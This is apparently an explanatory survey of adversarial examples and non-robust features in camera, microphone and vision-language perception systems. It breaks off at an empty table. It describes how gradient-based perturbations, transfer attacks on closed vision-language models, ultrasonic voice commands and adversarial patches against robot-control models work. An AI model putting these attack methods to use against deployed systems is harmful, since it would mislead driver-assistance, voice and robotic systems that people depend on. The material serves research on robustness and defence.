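# Non-robust features and imperceptible signals in learned perception systems

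## How a perception module works and what counts as an imperceptible signal

A perception module is the part of a machine that turns a raw signal, such as light or sound, into a description the rest of the machine can use. Driver-assistance systems and voice assistants both contain one. The module consists of a sensor, some signal processing and a learned model, which is a mathematical function whose numerical settings are determined by training on examples rather than by a programmer.

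Many of these modules respond to signals that people cannot perceive. A change in brightness too slight to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A statistical pattern that looks like noise can help a classifier identify the object in a photograph. A voice command carried on ultrasound can operate a phone without anyone nearby hearing it. These cases have different causes, although they seem similar.

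### From light to a list of objects

When a car's camera views a pedestrian at the kerb, light from the pedestrian passes through a lens and falls on an array of photosensitive elements, each of which measures only how much light arrives. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of vehicle camera security, describes the steps that follow. Because the elements do not measure colour, a mosaic of colour filters covers them, most often with one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of four. A readout circuit converts the measurements into digital numbers. An image signal processor then estimates the missing colours at each point, usually reduces the number of bits per pixel, and may also remove noise, correct the colours or compress the file. The learned model receives a grid of numbers, commonly three per pixel, each from 0 to 255.

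Engineers designed much of the processing that produces this grid to suit human viewers. According to *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025), these stages discard information and introduce artifacts that make machine performance worse. The learned model can therefore receive less information than the sensor measured, along with some patterns that were not in the scene.

The module's output is much simpler than its input. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving software, defines the output at time t as a list of boxes, B_t = {B_t¹, …, B_tᴺ}, where N is the number of objects detected and each box frames one of them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a classical design in which the perception module also classifies the objects and estimates their positions and velocities. A prediction module then forecasts their paths over the next several seconds,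 a planning module picks a trajectory for the car, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. If the pedestrian's box is missing, the planning module picks a trajectory as if the kerb were empty.

*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software for vehicles, describes the boxes as human-interpretable. An engineer can lay them over the video and check them, but the calculation that produced them is not readable in the same way. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe newer end-to-end driving models, in which a single network maps raw sensor input directly to steering and acceleration. Such a network need not produce a list of objects.

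### From sound to a command

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides a voice-controlled device, such as a telephone that dials a number on request, into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. In the microphone, sound pressure bends a thin membrane, which changes an electrical capacitance and yields a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, and a low-pass filter is meant to remove everything above 20 kHz, the conventional upper limit of human hearing. A converter samples the result, typically 44,100 times a second. Samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, so the digital recording can represent frequencies only up to about 22 kHz.

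Speech models often work with a narrower band than that. The models in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) take audio at 16,000 samples a second, so by the same arithmetic they receive no frequency above 8 kHz. In the LFM2 model, software cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands for each slice. The result is a log-mel spectrogram. This engineered step comes before the learned model and roughly imitates human hearing. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as listeners judge them. *Au-M-ol* (2026), which describes a medical speech model with 80 such bands, calls the representation aligned with human auditory perception.

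*Voxtral* (2025) describes two speech-and-text models from the company Mistral. An audio encoder turns the spectrogram into a series of vectors, an adapter reduces the series to 12.5 vectors a second, and a language model generates text from them. The text can be an answer to the speaker or a function call, which is a structured instruction that another program carries out. In the example, a function call makes the telephone dial.

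### Training as the reduction of prediction error

Training requires examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs with labels or, in Voxtral's case, stretches of audio paired with transcripts. The model makes a prediction for each example, and a loss function scores how wrong the prediction is. Training looks for the settings θ that make the average score as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

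Here xᵢ is the i-th of n inputs, yᵢ is its label, h_θ is the model with settings θ, and ℓ is the loss. A training program works out, for each setting, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then changes every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times.

No term in the formula refers to a human observer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) therefore conclude in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier will tend to use "any available signal". Ears and a tail are the obvious way for a person to recognise a cat, but the classifier treats them like any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

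Suppose that 1,000 photographs show cats or dogs, that the shape of the ears gives the right label for 900 of them, and that a faint regularity in the pixel values gives it for 950. Suppose also that the loss counts only mistakes, so it does not matter that ear shape is the only one of the two patterns that means anything to a viewer. A model that can use only one pattern does better with the pixel regularity, making 50 mistakes instead of 100. A model that can combine them may do better still if the two patterns fail on different photographs.

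The argument covers only the objective. A network's layout, or the procedure that adjusts its settings, could still make some patterns easier to learn than others, and these might or might not be the patterns that people use. A pattern also has to exist in the data and survive the signal processing before the learned model can use it to lower its loss. Ilyas and colleagues report that standard image collections do contain highly predictive patterns that people cannot perceive, but this is an experimental claim that does not follow from the formula.

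### Three reasons why people miss a signal

A signal counts as imperceptible here if human observers, under stated conditions, either do not detect it or do not recognise it as meaningful. This definition covers three different situations.

The signal may lie outside the range of the human senses, as ultrasound does. The upper limit of hearing, usually given as 20 kHz, varies with the volume and the listener's age, so a sound is inaudible only to certain listeners at a certain volume. *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes* (Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues, 2022) places the start of ultrasound at 17.8 kHz and cites studies that measured hearing thresholds at up to 28 kHz, given enough volume. In the paper's own screening, 15 of 21 people could reliably detect tones above 20 kHz at up to 125 decibels, which is extremely loud. *Effect of age-related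 extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, a study of dental drill noise, tested a sound made up only of components above 15 kHz. None of the 14 older adults could detect it, and neither could five of the 25 teenagers or seven of the 23 young adults.

Other signals fall within the range of the senses but are too weak to notice. Psychologists usually set the threshold of detection at the weakest stimulus that a person detects half the time. Raise the brightness of scattered pixels by one step out of 255 and the eye still receives all the light from the picture, yet a viewer will normally take the altered picture for the original. The learned model has no comparable threshold built in, because 127 and 128 are simply different numbers. (Experimenters who alter images on purpose usually cap the size of the change, but such a cap is a convention and not a measurement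 of eyesight.)

Finally, people may be able to detect a signal without knowing that it indicates anything. For example, anyone who looks closely might see a faint texture across an animal's fur without realizing that it predicts the species. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) displays pictures built from non-robust features, meaning patterns that help classification but that a small change to the image can remove or reverse, and describes them as "noise-like and meaningless to humans". Higher contrast would help a viewer see a signal that is too weak, but here it would only make the pattern look like stronger noise.

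*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, mentions both lower perceptual acuity and an inability to grasp patterns spread across the whole image, but doesn't settle which of these two difficulties explains why people miss non-robust features. The label "meaningless" may also be misleading. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that are only artifacts of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with others that people recognise. The entangled patterns may seem strange partly because of how researchers isolate and display them.

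### Responding to a signal and relying on it

A module responds to a signal if changing the signal changes the module's output. It relies on the signal if the signal contributes to its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A module responds to every signal it relies on, but it can also respond to signals that have never helped it answer correctly.

Research on shape and texture, which are both visible to people, shows why a model's preference between cues and its reliance on each cue need separate tests. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment with images that gave one object the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, often named the object that matched the texture, while people more often went by shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang,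 Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an experiment measures cue preference, meaning which cue a model follows when two disagree. It does not directly measure how much ordinary recognition depends on either cue.

Measuring reliance on a cue requires removing it and counting the errors. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), using 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. When they smoothed away texture, a standard convolutional network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, the network kept 28%, while their 20 human participants kept 76%. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture.

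Jiang and colleagues dispute the inference. Shuffling may simply destroy more of the information that separates the categories than smoothing does, in which case the larger drop reflects the damage to the image as well as the habits of the network. They therefore compared operations at equal damage, using the index

SDI = 1 − J_cond / J_clean

where J is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, computed from a fixed set of hand-built image measurements before and after the operation. They also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks that they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which points back to texture.

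The correction is sensible, but it makes the result depend on whether hand-built measurements assess damage fairly, and the change of operation makes the two studies harder to compare. The problem is worse with an imperceptible pattern, because nobody can check by eye that an operation removed the pattern and left everything else alone.

A model can also respond to a signal it does not rely on. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls altered inputs "adversarial bugs" when they exploit a blind spot in a particular set of model weights and use no predictive pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues, who mainly argue that models rely on non-robust features, accept that such examples can exist.

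### Where the response arises

An ultrasonic command takes effect in the microphone, before the learned model processes the recording. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor security, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a sensor's intended conversion, such as audible sound into a voice recording, its in-band mapping. An out-of-band mapping is an unintended conversion. For example, microphones also produce voice recordings from suitably modulated ultrasound and from laser light. Cameras have comparable weaknesses. Kühr and colleagues list sensitivity to infrared light and the moiré effect, in which a fine pattern in the scene interacts with the sensor's grid and disturbs classification. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples, which are objects altered to mislead a learned model, from their survey because these exploit no flaw in the sensor.

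Giving the digital recording to a person is a rough way to tell the two origins apart. In the ultrasonic case, the person hears speech because the microphone's circuits have shifted the command into the audible band, and the learned model that transcribes it is working normally. With an adversarial image, the person sees an ordinary picture, and the oddity appears only in the model's output.

The three distinctions are independent, in the sense that a signal's place on one does not fix its place on another.

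| Signal | Why people miss it | Where the response arises | Does the module rely on it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice command on ultrasound | Outside the range of hearing | Sensor | No | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ultrasonic hum that a wide-band microphone records faithfully and a model uses to identify a machine | Outside the range of hearing | Learned model | Yes | Hypothetical |
| Slight pixel change that exploits a blind spot in one set of weights | Below the threshold of detection | Learned model | No | *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* |
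| Faint noise from one camera, which took most of the photographs of one class | Below the threshold of detection | Sensor | Yes | Hypothetical |
| Faint texture typical of a class | Visible but not recognised as meaningful | Learned model | Yes | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Fine pattern that causes moiré in the camera | Visible but not recognised as meaningful | Sensor | No | Kühr and colleagues |

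A speech model with a 16 kHz input could not go in the second row, because ultrasound itself never reaches the model in training or in use.

The developer of any of these modules can know its circuit diagram, its training data, its loss function, every number in the network and its accuracy on a test set. This is enough to explain the ultrasonic command, since the physics of the microphone explains why the telephone dialled. It may not be enough for the faint texture, because a developer with all of that information can still be unable to say which pattern led the network to label the photograph as it did. Ilyas and colleagues argue that developers cannot pursue explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model separately from training the model.

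## Adversarial perturbations

A developer can calculate a small change to a photograph that makes a network mislabel it, even without knowing which pattern led the network to its original label. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. The calculation requires only the network's parameters and the same mathematics that training uses. Much of the evidence that image models respond to changes people cannot see comes from deliberate searches for such perturbations.

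### The discovery

Research on the problem began with security software. People who send spam or malicious files have a reason to alter them until a filter lets them through. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes a general method for doing this, which lowers the classifier's "malicious" score step by step while keeping the total change under a fixed limit.

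They tried the method on detectors that judge PDF files by how often certain keywords occur. The simplest detector was a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past this detector. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7. They did not claim that people would miss the changes.

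In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a label they had chosen. These changes could be too small to see. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as an ostrich. The average change across 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

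Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. The networks therefore tolerated large changes in most directions better than much smaller changes in directions chosen to cause errors.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

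Comparing such results requires a measure of size. If an image consists of n numbers, a perturbation δ is a list of n changes, δ₁ to δₙ, one for each number. Researchers mostly use two measures, called norms:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many numbers change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm an experimenter allows.

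Each photograph in CIFAR-10, for example, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight brightness steps. If they all change by the full eight steps, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget of 0.5 that is also common for CIFAR-10. That L2 budget allows a change of 127 steps to a single value, which exceeds the L-infinity budget, or a change of about 2.3 steps to every value.

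A budget only makes sense if the correct label stays the same everywhere within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could label correctly. They use the L-infinity norm as a stand-in for visual similarity and leave better measures to future research.

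### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a very simple model is enough to produce the effect. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding the results. It assigns one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. A perturbation therefore changes the score by

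w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L-infinity budget, the largest possible increase comes from raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by

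(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose that each input still moves by 8/255, but that a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. About half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the typical shift is

(8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

Suppose a classifier converts its score into a probability with the logistic function. A photograph with a score of 0.48 gets a probability of 62% for "cat". An aligned perturbation in the opposite direction lowers the score to –0.48 and the probability to 38%, so the label changes. The random perturbation is the same size under either norm, but it changes the probability by no more than about half a percentage point.

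The advantage of an aligned perturbation over a random one grows with the number of inputs. Tossing 3,072 coins and counting heads as +1 and tails as –1 typically gives a total about 55 away from zero, whereas placing every coin heads up gives 3,072. In general, the aligned total grows with n and the random total with √n, so the aligned perturbation is √n times as effective. That factor is about 3.5 for 12 inputs and about 55 for 3,072, although the L-infinity norm is the same in both cases.

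This argument assumes that the average weight stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. If the weights shrink proportionally instead, the aligned shift stays at 0.96 however many inputs there are. The ratio of the aligned shift to the random shift still grows, and this ratio explains how a classifier can tolerate noise but fail on a chosen perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25. People can see changes of that size but can still read the digits. The perturbation, a picture of the signs of the classifier's weights, looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

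Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same easily computed perturbation to work on them, and it did. In one case, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, gave a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

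### Searching with the gradient

In a deep network, no single list of weights shows which way to move each input. The gradient takes its place. Training asks how the loss would change if each setting of the network increased slightly. An attacker asks how the loss would change if each number in the image increased slightly, and moves every number in the direction that makes the loss larger:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h_θ(x), y))

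Here ℓ is the training loss, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image x, and the parameters θ stay fixed. For a linear classifier, this formula gives the worst perturbation within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming the total perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget.

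This search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. This suggests that gradient search seldom misses a much worse perturbation, although a rare one that gradients do not lead to could still exist.

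The search can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks' scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the search without a direction to follow and made the networks seem much more resistant than other classifiers. The search worked once they added a term that pulled the files towards harmless ones.

### Transfer between models

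An attacker often doesn't need the target's settings, because a perturbation computed on one model can also succeed against another. This is called transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes for their PDF detectors on only 100 files, labeled by the detectors themselves. Perturbations computed on the substitutes were only slightly less successful than those computed on the originals.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations transfer between networks that share no training data. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled a network trained on one half produced an error rate of 5.9% in the network trained on the other half, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect is weak, but the smallest perturbation that fools the first network only just crosses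 its boundary between two labels, and the other network's boundary may be in a slightly different place. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 on the brightness scale, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

Transfer was the hardest fact for early explanations of adversarial examples to account for. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy pockets that are extremely rare but lie close to nearly every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. The space of possible images has enough dimensions to hold such pockets, and their rarity would explain why networks that have them still do well on test sets. But high dimensionality doesn't explain why two separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the wrong label persisted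 over a wide range as they moved an image further in the direction of the gradient's signs, so the adversarial examples in their tests formed broad regions instead of isolated pockets.

Another early explanation was overfitting. A training set is finite, so a network's outputs away from the training examples are partly accidental, and an attacker could look for these accidents. If so, different networks should have different accidents, and combining several networks should average them away. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. Perturbations designed against one of them still gave the combination an error rate of 87.9%. This result is not decisive, because networks trained on the same data could also share accidents of that data. The experiment with the two halves is better evidence against overfitting, since its networks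 had no training examples in common.

The linear explanation better accounts for why perturbations transfer between models. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one model's weights will be roughly aligned with the others'. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier perturbed images computed on a deep network. When both were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time. A deliberately non-linear model matched the deep network only 54.3% of the time.

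Similar weights explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, but not why the models learn similar weights, or why those weights follow patterns that mean nothing to people. Goodfellow and colleagues answer that the models all generalise from the same kind of data, but they don't identify what in the data the weights respond to. Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that the models share non-robust features, which do predict the label.

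Many deep networks compute functions made of linear pieces. The claim that these networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear" predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that there are more boundaries between pieces in the adversarial direction than in random directions. This counts against the claim as a literal description of deep networks. The sum of many small effects is still enough to explain adversarial examples in linear classifiers, and it may be part of the explanation for deep networks.

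### Adversarial training

Networks made of nearly linear parts can also become more resistant, which means that the parts alone don't determine the outcome. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a developer trains the network on perturbed images with the correct labels attached. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y) ]

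The inner part is a search for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss on an image. The outer part is a search for the settings θ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses, E[…]. In practice, a training program perturbs each batch of images by gradient search, then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the perturbed versions. It repeats both steps because the old perturbations may not be the worst ones for the adjusted network. With a seven-step search, each adjustment requires seven extra gradient calculations.

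Adding random noise to the training images takes much less computation but gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate under attack of 89.4% with ordinary training, 86.2% with random changes of the same size as the attack, and 17.9% with one-step gradient perturbations. The poor result for random noise fits the linear example, since random changes hardly move the score and so give the network little to learn from.

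However, that last figure came from a test with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the budget is large, a network trained this way adapts to the narrow set of perturbations the one-step formula produces and cannot resist a many-step search. They used the many-step search for training as well. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their network correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of images under their strongest attack. The same kind of network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on ordinary images. Small networks did badly, and some gave every image the same label, apparently because fitting all the perturbed versions of an image takes more capacity than fitting the image alone.

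Adversarial training also changed which perturbations transferred to the network. Perturbations computed on a normally trained copy hardly affected the adversarially trained network, which still labelled at least 85.6% of the images correctly. Perturbations computed on a second adversarially trained copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. The training seems to have removed most of the responses that the network would have shared with normally trained networks, but left others that adversarially trained networks share.

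The inner search is good but can miss the worst perturbation within the budget, so a low loss on an image does not guarantee that every perturbation within the budget would leave its label unchanged. A published robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

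RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack on it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. In the table, the robust models for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, are the ones RobustBench lists first. The last column and the row for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, come from *VanillaBench*.

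| Test set and L-infinity budget | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by almost 28 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' experiment, but an attacker can still make the best model fail on more than a quarter of the images. The model dates from 2024, and its developers used 300 million synthetic images to train it. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that RobustBench listed no robust model newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting their models.

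The ImageNet figure is probably a little too high because it was measured only with AutoAttack. The model uses MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. When researchers adapted AutoAttack to MeanSparse, the robust accuracy of other MeanSparse models fell from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100.

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also differ in design from the robust ones. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the budget in the table, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most dependable, because both models had the same design in all 30 comparisons, whereas about half of the comparisons overall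 used a closely related design. A loss of 8.5 points means about one more mistake for every 12 ordinary photographs, even if nobody attacks the system.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Developers of the leading models do not publish their models' parameters, so outside researchers have to rely on transfer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested five closed models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study used 1,000 pairs of images for each model and perturbed one image in each pair so that the model would respond to it as if it were the other. The average success rate was 66.7%.

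The strongest earlier method averaged 45.2% on the same pairs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate more than doubled, from 25.0% to 55.7%, though the model had not changed. A low success rate can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a robust model.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) illustrates what such a failure looks like to a user. The researchers uploaded perturbed images through the ordinary browser interfaces of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. All three described a panda as a dog, and they described a perturbed photograph of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often the attack works.

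Vulnerability varies widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which covers open models, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer succeeded more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2% against Phi-3.5-Vision. Newer models may also be harder to attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more resistant than small GPT-4.1 models, although its attack altered text as well as images, so better image handling may not explain all of the improvement.

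Combining these percentages into an overall rate would be a mistake, because the studies use different attacks and define success differently. But they all show that perturbations computed on other models still work against vision-language models in current use, despite more than a decade of research on defences.

### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. They are vulnerable too, but the recent tests used printed patches and other visible objects, so those tests are weak evidence about imperceptible changes. A patch makes a large change to one part of the image, which a person can see but would regard as irrelevant to the task. The perturbations described so far instead spread tiny changes across the whole image.

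In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without an attack and 12% of 50 trials with a patch. Its success rate on a second task, moving a toy tiger between two bowls, fell from 58% to 8%. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), placing a patterned sphere three centimetres across in the scene reduced the success rates of two models, RDT and Pi0, by an average of 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points.

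Any strange object might distract a robot, so *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares adversarial patches with a plain one. In simulation, the robot-control model OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 39.5% with a plain patch, 86.0% with a patch optimised without full access to the model, and 100% with one optimised with full access. The researchers also held a printed patch in front of the camera of a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back.

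## Non-robust features: the definition and the experiments behind it

Goodfellow and colleagues did not identify what in the training data leads separately trained networks to learn similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the cause is non-robust features, patterns in ordinary photographs that predict the correct label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained for accuracy learn these patterns, and attackers change them. To test the idea, the researchers defined the patterns mathematically and then built training sets in which almost nothing else could lead a network to the correct label.

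### Useful features and robust features

The definitions are simplest with two classes. Let x be an image, and let its label y be +1 for a cat and –1 for a dog. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image. It could measure how furry the animal looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that has no meaning to people. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

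A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E[…] is the average over images and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label. The largest ρ that satisfies the inequality is the feature's usefulness, which cannot exceed 1 after the scaling.

To define robustness, they add an attacker. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

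E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those with an L2 norm of at most 0.5. For each image, the attacker chooses the perturbation that reduces the feature's usefulness most. A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly above zero but it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Under attack, such a feature points to the wrong label on average, so it is worse than having no feature.

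Human perception affects these definitions only through the choice of Δ(x). If people give an image the same label before and after every allowed perturbation, they cannot depend on a feature that those perturbations reverse. A feature can be robust under a small perturbation budget and non-robust under a larger one, so whether it is non-robust always depends on the budget.

In this framework, a classifier is linear in features rather than pixels. In a deep network, the features are the values in the last layer before the output. Ordinary training weights features by how much they lower the loss, and the loss does not depend on whether a feature would still be predictive under attack.

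### A worked example

A feature can be both very useful and non-robust if it combines many weak signals. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, credits this idea to Tsipras and colleagues.

Suppose an input has 10,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1, where the label y is either +1 or −1. The sign of a single coordinate agrees with the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 coordinates also has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign agrees with the label 99.87% of the time.

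Now an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.06 in the direction opposite to the label. The shift is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in each coordinate, but it moves the expected value of the average from 0.03y to –0.03y, so the sign of the average agrees with the label only 0.13% of the time.

The same result follows from the definitions. The average square of this feature is 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001, so scaling divides it by √0.001 ≈ 0.0316. Its usefulness is 0.03/0.0316 ≈ 0.95 on ordinary inputs and −0.03/0.0316 ≈ −0.95 under attack.

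For any linear feature, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs, Goh splits the usefulness under attack into two parts:

usefulness under attack = ordinary usefulness – ε × ‖a‖* / ‖a‖Σ

Under an L-infinity budget, ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, and ‖a‖Σ is the typical size of the feature on the data before scaling. In the example, the weights add up to 1 and the typical size is 0.0316, so a budget of 0.06 subtracts 1.90 from 0.95. A budget of 0.01 subtracts 0.32, which leaves 0.63, so the feature is robust at that budget. It becomes non-robust once the budget exceeds 0.03.

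Suppose the input also has one large, visible coordinate that equals y 95% of the time and –y the rest of the time. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier does better by following the average if nobody attacks, but by following the visible coordinate if it has to withstand the shift. Following the visible coordinate lowers its ordinary accuracy by almost five percentage points. This may partly explain why robust image classifiers also lose ordinary accuracy.

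Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He broke the images down into basic patterns and measured how useful and how robust each one was. Patterns made of fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single pattern was clearly useful and non-robust. But when he added all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, each with the sign that agreed with the label, the sum was useful and non-robust. This is the same mechanism as in the example with 10,000 coordinates.

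### Filtering a training set through a robust network

Because nobody has a list of the non-robust features in a photograph, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. They assumed that the network depended mostly on robust features, so an image that matched a photograph only in the values the network used would keep the robust features and lose the rest.

For each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set, they picked a second training photograph at random, regardless of its label. They then altered the second photograph over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same values as the first in the last layer of the robust network, and gave it the first photograph's label. Because they picked the second photograph at random, anything left over from it should be useless for predicting that label. This assumes that the gradient steps do not change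 any features that the robust network does not use.

They trained a new network on these "robustified" images using standard training, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they built another set of images by the same procedure, but with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training images and method | Ordinary test images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
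|---|---|---|---|
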